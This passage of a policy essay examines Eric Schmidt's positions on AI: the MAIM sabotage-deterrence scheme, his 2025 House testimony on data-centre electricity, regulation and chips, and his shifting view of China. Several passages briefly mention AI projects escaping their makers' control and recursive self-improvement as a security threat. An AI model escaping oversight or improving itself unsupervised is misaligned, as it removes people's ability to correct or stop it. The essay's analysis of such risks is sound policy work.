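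Resilience and MAIM can't both be policy for the same data centres, since resilience means protecting them and MAIM means leaving them exposed. The choice depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers anyone total control. If he is right, a threat of sabotage adds danger and solves little. If automated research produces a jump like the one in the example above, a follower that promised not to interfere would have to accept a thousandfold disadvantage on trust. Protecting data centres would also make it harder to stop a project that had escaped its makers' control.

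### Restraint between rivals, or a substitute for agreement

The books advise hostile powers to talk and agree on limits to military AI, and MAIM departs from that advice less than its threats suggest. *The Age of AI* had already considered backing a non-proliferation effort with the threat of force, and *Genesis* had foreseen states sabotaging each other's AI, though without recommending it. The paper also applies the warning in *Genesis* about a single winner (caution 5) directly to the United States, a step *Genesis* left to its readers. Deterring recursions would also give researchers more time to align AI before it surpassed human intellect (caution 6). In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues leave room for a later recursion supervised by several states.

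The proposal fits less well with the warning that fear drives governments towards speed and secrecy (caution 4). A country that expects sabotage has a new reason to hide its work. Wildeford and Delaney write that such a country might fortify its projects, threaten massive retaliation, and make its progress hard for the enemy to judge. This is close to the outcome in *Genesis* in which the confident conceal their abilities and speed up. MAIM could therefore bring about an outcome that Schmidt had warned against a few months earlier.

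MAIM counts as restraint between rivals to the extent that it would stop bids for dominance. The paper also recommends talks, but agreement on limits is optional, and in MAIM's minimal form deterrence takes its place. Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime in which threatened sabotage stalls AI progress "without any international cooperation".

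The critics' objections apply most strongly to the minimal form. States can reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by letting in inspectors, agreeing on a line and leaving their data centres vulnerable, but each of these requires the rival's cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Those forms make MAIM an arms-control agreement with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed a similar arrangement in which states would first agree to an international moratorium and be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead expect the threat of force to help produce an agreement.

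Making threats before negotiating a treaty has some merit. Rivals who distrust each other are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences only after each could destroy the other. But they had years to negotiate, and each could count the other's missiles from space. If an AI's recursive self-improvement takes months and is hard to detect, countries may be threatening each other well before they agree on a treaty.

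It is uncertain how much of this Schmidt would defend. He did not sign the September reply, which puts more weight on verification and enforceable agreements than earlier presentations of MAIM had. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for a general audience by the same authors as the paper, is more one-sided in tone. It says the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and that the framework is meant to "maintain strategic advantage" as well as prevent escalation. A reader could easily take MAIM for a way of holding China back. In the paper, the same threat also restrains the United States, which is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's call, a month later, for America to get there first.

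## The April 2025 testimony on energy, compute and regulation

On 9 April 2025, Schmidt and Wang testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee about what the AI industry needed from government. They had published their deterrence proposal a month earlier, but neither mentioned it when he spoke. The other witnesses were David Turk, deputy energy secretary under President Biden, and Manish Bhatia of the memory-chip maker Micron. Schmidt asked for skilled immigrants, light regulation and, above all, electricity.

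### How *Genesis* led to the hearing

Guthrie, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, said he had read *Genesis* after hearing Schmidt present it at the Library of Congress, and that the book gave him "a sense of mission" for his chairmanship. According to the committee's transcript, he summed up Schmidt's message as the United States versus China, "and who will win the war for AI". He thought this contest mattered as much as the dollar's status as the world's reserve currency. He also remembered Schmidt saying that Europe had chosen not to grow. He did not mention the book's proposals for talks with China or its warning about racing.

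Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican who had met Schmidt at the Library of Congress dinner, had also read the book. He quoted one of Kissinger's favourite sayings, that the absence of alternatives clears the mind, and applied it to what he called an arms race with China. He asked whether this was such a moment for Congress, and Schmidt said it was.

These are listeners' impressions, but Schmidt did not correct Guthrie's summary when he had the chance. He thanked the chairman and gave an opening statement consistent with that summary, ending with what might happen if China reached superintelligence before America. The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) also presented his message as a race that the United States had to win. Guthrie had therefore probably understood the earlier presentation correctly. The emphasis at the Nixon Library, five weeks before the hearing,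 had been on peace and arms talks, but the legislators mainly took away the message about rivalry.

Schmidt himself brought up *Genesis* only once in the four-and-a-half-hour hearing. When Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, asked about skilled workers, Schmidt replied that he and his co-authors had studied polymaths for the book, that one polymath could create a trillion-dollar industry, and that America needed such people to live there rather than in China.

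### The forecasts of electricity demand

Schmidt told the committee that people were planning data centres of 10 gigawatts each. One such centre running all year would use 88 terawatt-hours, about 2% of the roughly 4,300 that the United States generates annually. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), the text he submitted, more cautiously mentions "discussions" about centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts, "even up to 10". Later in the hearing he gave 5 gigawatts as the typical need. Ten was therefore the top of the range, and the centres under discussion might not all be built.

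He then said that "many people" expected the industry's share of total generation to rise from 3% to 99%, a figure that can't be right. If everyone else kept using their current 4,100 terawatt-hours of electricity, that would be the remaining 1%, and data centres would need about 407,000 terawatt-hours. That is the output of some 46,000 large reactors, and Schmidt told the committee that the country had roughly 90. The 99 is probably not a printing error, because it appears both in the official record and in the opening part of Iyer's *Transcript* (2025), which Tech Policy Press published separately.

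He then gave the estimate he considered most likely, an additional 29 gigawatts by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030". It is not entirely clear whether the 67 includes the 29. He later told Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, that America needed about 90 gigawatts in the next three to five years, which suggests he was adding the two to make 96.

The table shows what each reading would mean. It starts from Turk's figure that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and assumes that the new centres run at full power all year while other consumption stays the same.

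| Growth in data centres' demand | Extra electricity per year (terawatt-hours) | Data centres' share of US generation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 gigawatts by 2027 | 254 | 10% |
| 67 gigawatts by 2030 (if this includes the 29) | 587 | 16% |
| 96 gigawatts by 2030 | 841 | 20% |

Schmidt's own estimate therefore rules out 99%. He may have meant 9%, since a rise from 3% to 9% is an ordinary forecast. Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, later told him that data centres might consume "upwards of 9 percent" of the country's electricity in about 2030, and Schmidt did not object. This is weak evidence that Schmidt meant 9%, because Allen was asking about something else and may have found the number elsewhere. The 9% figure also doesn't match the estimate Schmidt preferred, since about 25 extra gigawatts would be enough to reach it. If he did mean 9%, he mentioned one forecast and then endorsed another more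 than twice as high.

His written testimony gave a third figure, that the future of computation might require "100x more energy", but this doesn't explain the 99% either. If data centres used 100 times as much electricity as in 2023 and nobody else used more, their share would be about 82%. A hundredfold increase is also far larger than the increase implied by 96 gigawatts, which would multiply data centres' consumption by between five and six.

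Turk took his figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, which expected data centres to use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028. Schmidt's estimate for 2027 fits within that range, but his estimate for 2030 would put the share at about 20%. Bhatia cited a forecast that total American demand could rise by 128 gigawatts in five years. If Schmidt was right, data centres would make up three quarters of this increase, leaving a quarter for the new factories and electric heating that Turk also expected.

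A more recent forecast makes the 96 gigawatts look too high. In 2026 Spencer and Singh of the International Energy Agency expected data centres worldwide to use 465 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. Schmidt's estimate implies an increase of 841 terawatt-hours in the United States alone if the new data centres run at full power all year. Data centres seldom do, but even at an average of 60% the new ones would use about 505 terawatt-hours, still above the agency's worldwide figure. The agency could be wrong, since AI has surprised forecasters before.

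The difference matters because planning for the wrong amount of power could raise household bills. If Congress encourages companies to build for 96 gigawatts and only half the demand appears, households may pay for idle plants for decades. Planning for half would make electricity scarce and push up prices if the full demand did appear. Ocasio-Cortez said that some New York families were already paying $1,200 a month for energy, and Turk agreed that AI's growing consumption would add to people's bills. When Landsman asked about prices, Schmidt recommended more supply and more competition. That would help if the companies that want the electricity also carry the risk of building too much.

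### Why AI needs so much computing power

Schmidt told Ocasio-Cortez that a 90-gigawatt build-out was "insane", and explained why he thought the industry needed it. The ChatGPT most people knew turned language into more language. Newer systems reason through a problem in thousands of steps, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches and learns from those that work. They are less efficient than human brains, he said, but they discover new things. At Google he had overseen what was then the world's largest data centre, in Ohio, and he said the ones planned there now were ten times larger.

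In his written testimony, Schmidt expected "the real magic" to occur when AI systems could train themselves on data they had generated, "relying only on electricity to advance". As on the SCSP podcast, he expected this to come first in mathematics and programming, where systems would write and improve code "without human intervention" and then direct their own research. If he is right, the supply of power and chips will largely determine how fast AI improves, and a country short of electricity will fall behind however good its scientists are.

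This fits awkwardly with his paper on MAIM, the scheme to deter states from fully autonomous AI research. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, since the testimony is about research in mathematics and software and does not say that AI should design its own successors unsupervised. But a system that can improve code by itself could easily be used for AI research. The testimony warns of unpredictable "emergent behavior" from AGI, but it gives no such warning about research without people, and it does not mention that Schmidt considered one form of such research grounds for sabotage.

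His testimony is consistent with the paper on chips. He told Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, that America had made a mistake 25 years earlier by getting out of chipmaking, and that the CHIPS and Science Act was worth its cost. He said $40 billion of the money was for domestic chip production and $10 billion for research. He said a chip factory in Arizona had cost the Taiwanese company TSMC four times as much as one in Taiwan, partly because of labour and permits.

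Schmidt praised Congress for restricting China's access to chips but did not expect this to be enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had surprised everyone with a model on a par with some of the best. He said there was much evidence that Chinese developers had used distillation, which means asking another company's model questions and training on its answers. The industry had not found a way to stop this. He thought the best response was "more offense, not more defense", meaning investing to stay ahead.

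### Permits, reactors and solar panels

Much of the regulation Schmidt wanted to change concerned power stations and power lines. He said new transmission lines took 18 years on average, and he wanted the federal government to override the state and local rules that delayed them. Bhatia gave the example of a line from Oregon to Idaho that had been in planning for nearly 20 years. Developers who have raised the money may still wait years to connect a new plant to the grid. Schmidt called these delays "crazy", and R&D World reported that they were holding up hundreds of gigawatts of proposed projects, most of them renewables and storage.

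He also supported small modular reactors, which companies could make in factories and install where they need power, though none was in use in the United States. He complained that even a "fast" approval took 12 years, and said that decades earlier, regulators had set a permitting standard for radiation below the natural level. This was a call to relax a radiation safety rule, and nothing in his two books bears on it.

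His advice on imports was less consistent. He told Palmer that America should have full control of its own supply chain, including energy and chips. But when Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked about shortages of gas turbines, Schmidt suggested buying the cheap solar panels that China was allegedly dumping on the market. He could defend this exception because a panel keeps producing electricity even if its maker stops selling to America. Still, a country that relied on Chinese panels to expand its power supply would not have the full control he had recommended.

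### What he meant by light-touch regulation

In his opening statement, Schmidt asked for "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats". Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, asked what that involved. Schmidt replied that the government needed to understand, at a classified level, what China was doing, perhaps through a secret version of the AI safety institutes that several countries had set up to test models. He said American companies already knew about the dangers and were working hard to reduce them, and that he belonged to a group that discussed this informally every week. He called an agreement under which the government knew what the companies were doing "probably a good thing", and said this was what he meant by a light touch.

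The agreement Schmidt described would give the government information but no stated power to act on it. If officials learned that a company was about to release a model that could help someone make a virus, the agreement alone would not let them stop the release. The information would still be useful, because officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about, and companies may behave better if they know someone is looking. The agreement resembles the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order, which Schmidt had discussed at Stanford.

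Turk wanted the government to do more. He pointed out that AI companies do not employ experts on nuclear or biological weapons, and should not be expected to, so they may not recognise a dangerous answer from their own models. He wanted compulsory testing by government specialists before models were released, and agreed that the tests had to be efficient. His case is stronger than Schmidt's for these weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and a company's good intentions can't replace it. Wang proposed stricter rules for uses such as medicine and finance, with fewer limits on the underlying technology, and testing standards that the United States could promote abroad.

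Schmidt might reply that heavy rules for American companies would not bind Chinese ones. He told Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, that Chinese developers were giving their models away as open source, which is very hard to regulate. He expected Congress to end up regulating American companies "pretty well" because their work was so important, but added, "I am not calling for it." The limited reach of American rules is a real difficulty, though it affects some rules more than others. A rule can still stop an American company from providing a terrorist with a better model than China's, even if it can't stop the terrorist from using a Chinese one.

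Schmidt called overregulation Europe's main mistake and said that growth "solves every problem in a democracy". But he was willing to support laws against specific harms. When Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat, asked about AI toys that form relationships with children, Schmidt recommended raising the age in the federal law on children's online privacy from 13 to 16. He also suggested narrowing Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, to deal with the worst harms. He told Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, that a single national privacy law would be good but hard to achieve. He also told her that he fully supported the bill against non-consensual deepfakes that the committee had passed the day before.

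In these answers, Schmidt consistently preferred to let companies develop AI freely and have Congress deal with extreme cases. This is reasonable for children's safety, since people can see the harm and legislators can correct a law that doesn't work. But with superintelligence, the first extreme case might be irreversible.

The following month, committee Republicans supported a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own laws against harms from AI, according to Schrier (2025), in *Rep. Schrier Opening at Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Schmidt had complained about overlapping local, state and federal rules, but he asked the federal government to override the states only for power lines. Wang, not Schmidt, had asked for a single federal standard for AI, and he wanted it to include safeguards. There is no sign that Schmidt's testimony led to the ban.

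### Safeguards in the written testimony

The written testimony is closer to the books. In it, Schmidt wrote that AGI should align with human values and that "humans, not machines" should remain in control, particularly of lethal systems. He said this would require ethical frameworks, "robust governance structures" and possibly regulation "focused on liability in extreme cases". He warned that people might use AI to modify pathogens or find unknown weaknesses in software, and that AI might erode "our very notion of truth". He also called for international cooperation on safety.

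However, few of his recommendations addressed these concerns. The main institution he proposed for AI was a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, which would identify important technologies, draw up national plans and cut through bureaucracy. He did not propose that it check whether AI was safe. He also listed five priorities for federal investment: the electricity grid, a mix of energy sources, cybersecurity, domestic manufacturing and open-source AI. He mentioned AI safeguards only under the last, where he said developers should create them while speeding up innovation. He did not say what the robust governance structures would be or who would run them.

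Liability was his most definite suggestion. If companies must pay for the harm their systems cause, they have a reason to be careful before releasing them, and the government doesn't have to decide in advance how to make each system safe. The suggestion resembles his advice to Stanford students to let lawyers clean up the mess afterwards, but it is more responsible. The threat of a lawsuit works best when the company can afford the damages and the victims can prove who caused the harm. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and if its AI escaped control, there might be no court left to hear the case. A liability law for extreme cases would therefore be least effective against the worst harms, unless it also required insurance or testing beforehand.

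Although he had several opportunities in person, he did not mention human control of weapons or say whether a person should approve an American drone's targets. He told Guthrie that a war over Taiwan would be fought with swarms of intelligent drones, whose manoeuvres nobody could anticipate, and that America was not ready. He told Palmer that China was building autonomous, robotic forces. On both occasions he gave this as a reason to act quickly.

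In separate testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee, Schmidt said he could not work out how to make AI reliable enough to run "a war that occurs faster than human decision making", according to The Sociable's *Putting AI in charge of a millisecond war*. *The Age of AI* raises almost exactly the same concern about speed. Schmidt did not repeat this concern to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which may be partly because that committee has no responsibility for the armed forces. But he did speak to it at length about Chinese weapons.

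### Which of the books' cautions reached Congress

| Caution from the books | In writing | In person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human control of lethal force | Humans should remain in control | Not mentioned; drones were a reason to hurry |
| 2. Human judgement | AI may erode the notion of truth | He hoped every company would use AI for strategic decisions |
| 3. Talks between rivals | The US and China need channels to discuss shared dangers | Not mentioned |
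| 4. The danger of racing | Not mentioned; "We are in a race, and we must win" | Not mentioned; a rival six months ahead might be impossible to catch |
| 5. The danger of a single winner | Only if the winner is China | Only if the winner is China |
| 6. Alignment first | AGI should align with human values, but not necessarily before development continues | Not mentioned |
| 7. Safeguards in every system | Mentioned for open-source AI and for AGI | Companies are "trying very hard" to keep models safe |
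| 8. Corporate power | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of the cautions that Schmidt kept appeared in his written testimony, in weaker form. He left out the two about racing and corporate power, and changed the meaning of the one about a single winner. In *Genesis* that caution applies to any winner, but Schmidt warned Congress only about China. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, asked the witnesses to explain to the public why winning mattered so much. Schmidt said that within ten years every American would have the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone, and asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" *Genesis* also raises concerns about what would happen to people's own thinking when they could consult such a machine, whoever had made it.

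The setting partly explains this. Schmidt had five minutes for his opening statement, and most members asked about electricity, immigration or tariffs. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, had run out of time when she asked what safeguards he would suggest, so she requested a written answer, which he agreed to send. Although he was not obliged to summarise his book at an energy hearing, the hearing was held because of the book, and Guthrie had wanted the whole committee to learn what was in it.

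Schmidt openly criticised the administration's policies before the Republican-led committee, so fear of annoying his hosts does not explain why he left the cautions out. He said that tariffs were tax increases and that the administration's cuts to university research would harm the country for 50 years. When Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether America could beat China in AI if the administration kept up its treatment of immigrants and universities, Schmidt answered "No." Guthrie said afterwards that he had invited Schmidt to tell members what they needed to hear. Almost all of Schmidt's criticisms concerned how America could win. *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*, the House committee's own account of the day, reports that Guthrie called for rules that left room for innovation and for massive amounts of energy.

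The written testimony gave a fairer idea of the books, though readers would have had to look for it. Schmidt made the case for talking to China at the end of a passage on Chinese ambitions, where he wrote that "dialogue remains crucial" and that the two countries needed channels to deal with dangers such as bioterrorism and accidental escalation. In the next sentence he returned to the need to "compete vigorously".

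## From reaching superintelligence first to talking with China

Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within a decade, and that it was "crucial that America get there first". In October 2026, according to China Daily, he told a business summit in San Francisco that the AI contest between the two countries was not zero-sum. Between these dates he changed his mind about whether chip controls were working and began giving more weight to how widely each country uses AI. He had already supported talking to China before 2026, though he said very little about it in his testimony.

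His reason for wanting America to be first was military. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that everyone worried about Taiwan, but he was much more concerned about superintelligence. If China reached it first, he said, the balance of power would change "in ways that we have no way of understanding, predicting, or dealing with". He asked members to imagine attacks that nobody could foresee, from an opponent more intelligent than they were.

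Some of his listeners may already have favoured a crash programme. A month earlier, Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that policymakers in Congress were considering one, and that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project". In their newly published paper on deterrence, Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang tried to dissuade the policymakers by arguing that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage.

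In his written testimony, Schmidt did say that the two countries needed channels to address "shared existential risks". His examples, bioterrorism and accidental escalation, are the easiest subjects to discuss because neither government wants either to happen. He did not suggest discussing the race to superintelligence, the subject on which the deterrence paper most strongly recommended inspections and agreed limits. In his closing paragraph, he even listed safety talks among the ways for America to "secure its technological leadership". Besides channels, the books call for rivals to compare limits on military AI and manage its dangers jointly.

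### A lead or a monopoly

One way to reconcile the testimony with the deterrence paper is to distinguish a competitive lead from a monopoly on superintelligence. Mark Beall (2025) made a similar distinction before another House committee that June, saying that America was in two races with China. One was for commercial dominance, which would bring an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and great powers had competed in this way before. The other was an unprecedented race for superintelligence. A government could try to win the commercial race while deterring everyone, itself included, from rushing to build superintelligence, which is close to what the deterrence paper recommends.

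However, Schmidt was talking about superintelligence when he said that America had to get there first. His remark fits the paper only if he meant that America should get there slightly before China and not use its lead to shut China out. Suppose America would reach superintelligence in January and China in July. America would have only a six-month lead unless it used that time to stop China, for example by disabling its data centres, which would give America a monopoly.

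The distinction therefore depends on how much a country could do with superintelligence before its rival caught up. Schmidt's warning to the committee about unforeseeable attacks assumes that the first country to get there could do a great deal. China's leaders could assume the same of an American lead, and they would have only America's word that it would not exploit that lead. The paper predicts sabotage in this situation. Schmidt could consistently tell Congress that a Chinese lead is frightening and an American lead of the same length is harmless only if he trusts Washington far more than Beijing. He may well do so, but China's leaders do not share that trust.

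He could also argue that deterrence requires America to stay near the front in AI, because a country that fell far behind might lack the cyberweapons to stop a rival's project. That is a good reason to invest, but it does not require America to be first, since in the paper's scheme the country that is behind deters the one that is ahead.

The most charitable explanation is that Schmidt was ranking outcomes. He may think it best if nobody makes a bid for dominance, second best if America reaches superintelligence first, and worst if China does. On this reading, he compared the second and third outcomes for Congress and argued for the first in the paper. These positions are consistent, and he probably believes something like this. But the committee heard only part of the ranking, so a legislator who acted on the testimony might vote for the project the paper opposes without having heard that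 China might attack it.

He came closest to mentioning this danger in a written list of risks from China, which included a "monopoly leadership position" and "initiating preparatory attacks". The second phrase is unclear, but it could refer to the kind of sabotage described in the paper. He applied the word "monopoly" only to China, and he titled the document's last part "Securing American Dominance in the 21st Century". Wang's first recommendation to the committee was to "dominate", though he was talking about data. A Chinese official who read the paper and then the testimony would have had reason to doubt that the paper's American authors wanted to restrain both sides.

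But Schmidt had not given up the paper's argument. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned in a TED talk in May of how the race for AI dominance could go wrong, and repeated the warning in June at SCSP's AI expo in Washington. In his scenario, a fast-moving competitor is only about six months behind the United States. Within four months, he had published a warning against a race for dominance, told Congress that America had to reach superintelligence first, and then given the warning twice more. He is very unlikely to have changed his mind each time.

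### Using AI more widely

Starting in May 2025, Schmidt wrote a series of essays on China for The New York Times with Selina Xu, who researches China and AI for his family office. The first, *DeepSeek. Temu. TikTok. China Tech Is Starting to Pull Ahead*, begins with a meeting in July 2023 between China's top leaders, Kissinger and Schmidt. In the opening passage, reprinted in New Savanna's *The Middle Kingdom Rising* (2025), Schmidt and Xu write that the leaders did not seem to have fully grasped the power of AI. When Xu returned to China 19 months later, people talked about DeepSeek and other chatbots over dinner. Almost two years before he testified, Schmidt had himself taken part in the high-level contact that his books recommend.

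The second essay, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, appeared on 19 August 2025. According to the extracts in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025), Schmidt and Xu worried that the industry's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and leading it to neglect the technology it already had. They cited the cost, including data centres at more than $100 billion and signing bonuses of more than $100 million for some researchers. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were putting AI into hospitals, cars, home appliances and the messaging app WeChat, and farmers were holding competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest.

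In the essay, Schmidt and Xu are also much less sure that superintelligence is coming than Schmidt was in his testimony. In April, he told Congress that the AI revolution was "underhyped". In August, he and Xu wrote that science had "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence beyond the human level. They cited an academic AI society's survey of 475 respondents, more than three quarters of whom thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. The statements are compatible, because superintelligence could be possible within ten years even if nobody yet knows how to build it. But Schmidt's testimony gave the committee little sense of this uncertainty.

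A more serious problem for the April argument is that Schmidt and Xu described China as "far less concerned with creating A.I. powerful enough to surpass humans". If they were right, America's main rival was not trying very hard to win the race Schmidt had told Congress to win. He could answer that China might change course once it saw America succeeding, and that its engineers could catch up quickly. That is a reason to watch China closely and stay capable, but it weakens the case for hurrying.

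Schmidt and Xu objected to a country being "solely fixated" on AGI, but they did not recommend slowing down. They expected the most advanced systems to keep improving while people found more uses for them. Their argument was based on the worry that America might fall behind, not on safety. Still, their description of China suggests that an agreement between rivals not to pursue superintelligence might be easier to reach than Schmidt's testimony implied, because a government that does not much want to build it gives up little by promising not to try.

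He kept both goals in an essay of his own for TIME that December, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025), which described several overlapping contests. American companies led the push towards AGI, which he still thought could shift the global balance of power. China was aiming for AI to reach 90% of key sectors by 2030, and a poll found that 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of Americans. He wrote that America's greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era", and he wanted it to compete "on all fronts".

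In the online version, the words "greatest risk" link to the article on deterrence that Schmidt had co-written for TIME in March. The risk in that article was a superintelligence that might start a war or escape control. TIME's editors may have added the link. Around the same time, he also published his essay on Kissinger in TIME, in which he regretted that AI had no equivalent of the nuclear export controls. He evidently wrote about both competition and danger for the same readers within a few weeks, but kept the two subjects almost entirely separate.

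He also discussed an urgent race with China in robotic hardware when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis interviewed him at the Abundance Summit, according to The Singju Post.

### Chip controls and a six-month gap

Schmidt's clearest change of opinion was about chip controls. In April 2025 he told Congress that it had "done a great job" with restrictions meant to slow China. That September, he said on the All-In podcast that the controls had slowed China's pursuit of AGI but that Chinese companies excelled at applying AI, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025). The newsletter Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* had already grouped his August essay with a WIRED article on the American strategy of choking off China's chip supply.

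By May 2026 he thought the restrictions were starting to fail, according to IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese technology site's paraphrase of his English remarks at that year's SCSP expo. He said that he and others in government had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to have some effect. But he added that Chinese developers had built first-rate models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and had written software to get around the hardware's delays and design problems.

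Software that compensates for a weakness in Huawei's chips can narrow the gap between the US and China because it helps only the people who have to use those chips. If everyone learns to train models with half the computing, both countries benefit and their relative positions stay the same.

The Ukrainian newspaper ZN.UA went further than the Chinese site. According to the headline of *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, which reported a discussion between Schmidt and the economist Alan Blinder on 1 July 2026, Schmidt explained the "failure" of American strategy and said that China was only half a year behind in AI. "Failure" may be the newspaper's word, since a policy that is starting to fail is still having some effect.

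He has given that figure, or something near it, for almost two years:

| When and where he spoke | How far behind China was | How far behind he said it had been earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, Stanford | A couple of years | – |
| Late 2024, SCSP | Six months | – |
| December 2024, PBS | Closer than he had thought | About two years, in mid-2023 |
| April 2025, Congress | "Very close behind us" | – |
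| May 2026, SCSP expo | Under six months | One to two years, in about May 2025 |
| October 2026, Masters of Scale | About six months | One to two years, in 2024 or 2025 |

The last column is inconsistent with the middle one. Schmidt may have been measuring different things, such as the best published models in one case and the whole industry in another, or the Chinese paraphrases may have dropped a qualification.

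In either case, the weakening of chip controls explains Schmidt's more conciliatory tone in 2026 better than a shrinking lead does, because he already put the lead at about six months when he was urging America to win. If America can no longer slow China down, it has to outrun China, threaten to sabotage its projects, or come to an agreement with it. Someone who had relied on the controls would have good reason to reconsider seeking an agreement, though the same facts could instead persuade Schmidt that America should move faster.

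### Open models outside American control

At the May 2026 expo, Schmidt also said that he liked America having a real competitor but did not like China's focus on promoting open-source AI. His reason, in IT之家's paraphrase, was that these systems would be largely outside American control, and outside anyone's control. The site's headline mentioned only the lack of American control. Two days later, another Chinese outlet, 观察者网, ran a widely shared video whose headline quoted him as saying "We don't like Chinese AI because it is not under American control" (*我们不喜欢中国AI， 因为不受美国控制”谷歌前CEO发言在外网炸锅了*, 2026).

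By then, his objection to how Chinese companies release their models had become an objection to Chinese AI in general, and the words about anyone's control were gone. Without them, he sounds as if he wants America to control the world's AI. His exact English words may differ from all three versions, but it is fairest to judge him by the fullest.

The worry about terrorists and the wish for American control lead to different policies. When a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them or reliably stop users from removing the safeguards. This is a good reason to worry about terrorists, and it fits the deterrence paper's advice to guard weights from theft, but it applies to American open models as much as to Chinese ones. The wish for American control is about influence, and worldwide use of open models from California would satisfy it.

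Schmidt seems to hold both views. He wrote in his testimony that there was a strong case for Western leadership in open-source AI, and in December 2025 he wanted America to "reclaim" that leadership, which suggests that uncontrolled models are not his only worry. The positions are compatible if companies publish their weaker models and guard their most dangerous ones, but someone would have to decide which models were too dangerous, and Chinese companies would have to follow the same rule. The talks he recommends would be a natural place to discuss it.

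Open models also affect the danger of a single winner (caution 5), because it is harder for any company or government to dominate the rest if dozens of countries can run a model almost as good as the best one. China's practice of releasing open models, which Schmidt dislikes, may therefore help prevent an outcome that *Genesis* warns about, even though it makes misuse by terrorists more likely.

### China's restraint and the call for cooperation

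Schmidt and Xu wrote more warmly about China in the summer of 2026. Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026), a blog post on their latest New York Times essay, says they reported on conversations with Chinese policymakers and were somewhat positive about China's restraint compared with America's. China had stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles and banned AI companions for minors, and its courts had ruled that employers could not dismiss workers just to replace them with AI.

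These restraints apply to use within one country, so they are not restraint between rivals. But they weaken the argument Schmidt made to Congress in April 2025 that America's overlapping rules slowed it down, while China, as an autocracy, could "just decide". In 2026 he was describing cases in which China had chosen to go more slowly.

The essay also called for a "populist AI agenda that treats the technology as a public project", modelled on NASA, and suggested sharing some of the industry's profits with citizens, perhaps through a national investment fund. This partly addresses the warning in *Genesis* about corporate power (caution 8), which was missing from his testimony. However, NASA is an odd model for reducing rivalry, since America built it up to beat the Soviet Union in space. In his testimony, Schmidt had used the Apollo programme to argue for public investment to compete with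 China.

His remarks at Masters of Scale on 22 October 2026 were the most conciliatory. China Daily's account, published eight days later, is a few sentences long and contains no direct quotation. Besides saying that China was not America's enemy, he reportedly wanted the two countries to use rational dialogue and cooperation to promote human well-being together. The last phrase is typical of Chinese official statements and may be the newspaper's own. Schmidt also praised the low cost of Chinese models and how quickly China puts AI to use, and predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. The newspaper presents this as a success for China, but Schmidt may have meant it as a warning to Americans, as he had in TIME ten months earlier.

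In April 2025 Schmidt had called China an adversary in writing and an opponent in person. A country can be an adversary in one field without being an enemy, and it is impossible to know how much the two descriptions differ without his English words.

### Whether his view changed

Schmidt may have told Congress and a business summit different things because his view had changed or because the audience had. His three essays in The New York Times, all written with Xu, are a more informative comparison because they addressed the same audience. In May 2025 he was alarmed at China's progress, that August he recommended adopting its habit of using AI widely, and in 2026 he expressed some approval of its restraint. Chief Organizer thought it no surprise that the last essay appeared in the Times and not in The Wall Street Journal, but the choice of newspaper can't explain a shift between essays that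 all appeared in the Times. Xu's influence may explain part of it.

Schmidt's message to SCSP audiences changed less. In late 2024 he described a race for dominance in AGI. In June 2025 he warned about how such a race could end, and in May 2026 he welcomed a real competitor but regretted that its models were beyond American control. He still treated China mainly as a rival.

His view therefore changed on chip controls and, to a lesser extent, on what America could learn from China. On dialogue, he mostly changed his emphasis. He had met China's leaders with Kissinger in 2023 and had recommended talks in *Genesis*, in the deterrence paper and in one passage of his testimony. He said little about talks when asking Congress for power stations, and more when speaking to business people. He could reasonably believe that America should stay ahead and keep talking. But he has not withdrawn the claim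 that America must reach superintelligence first, and China's leaders are unlikely to negotiate seriously about it with a country that intends to get there before them.

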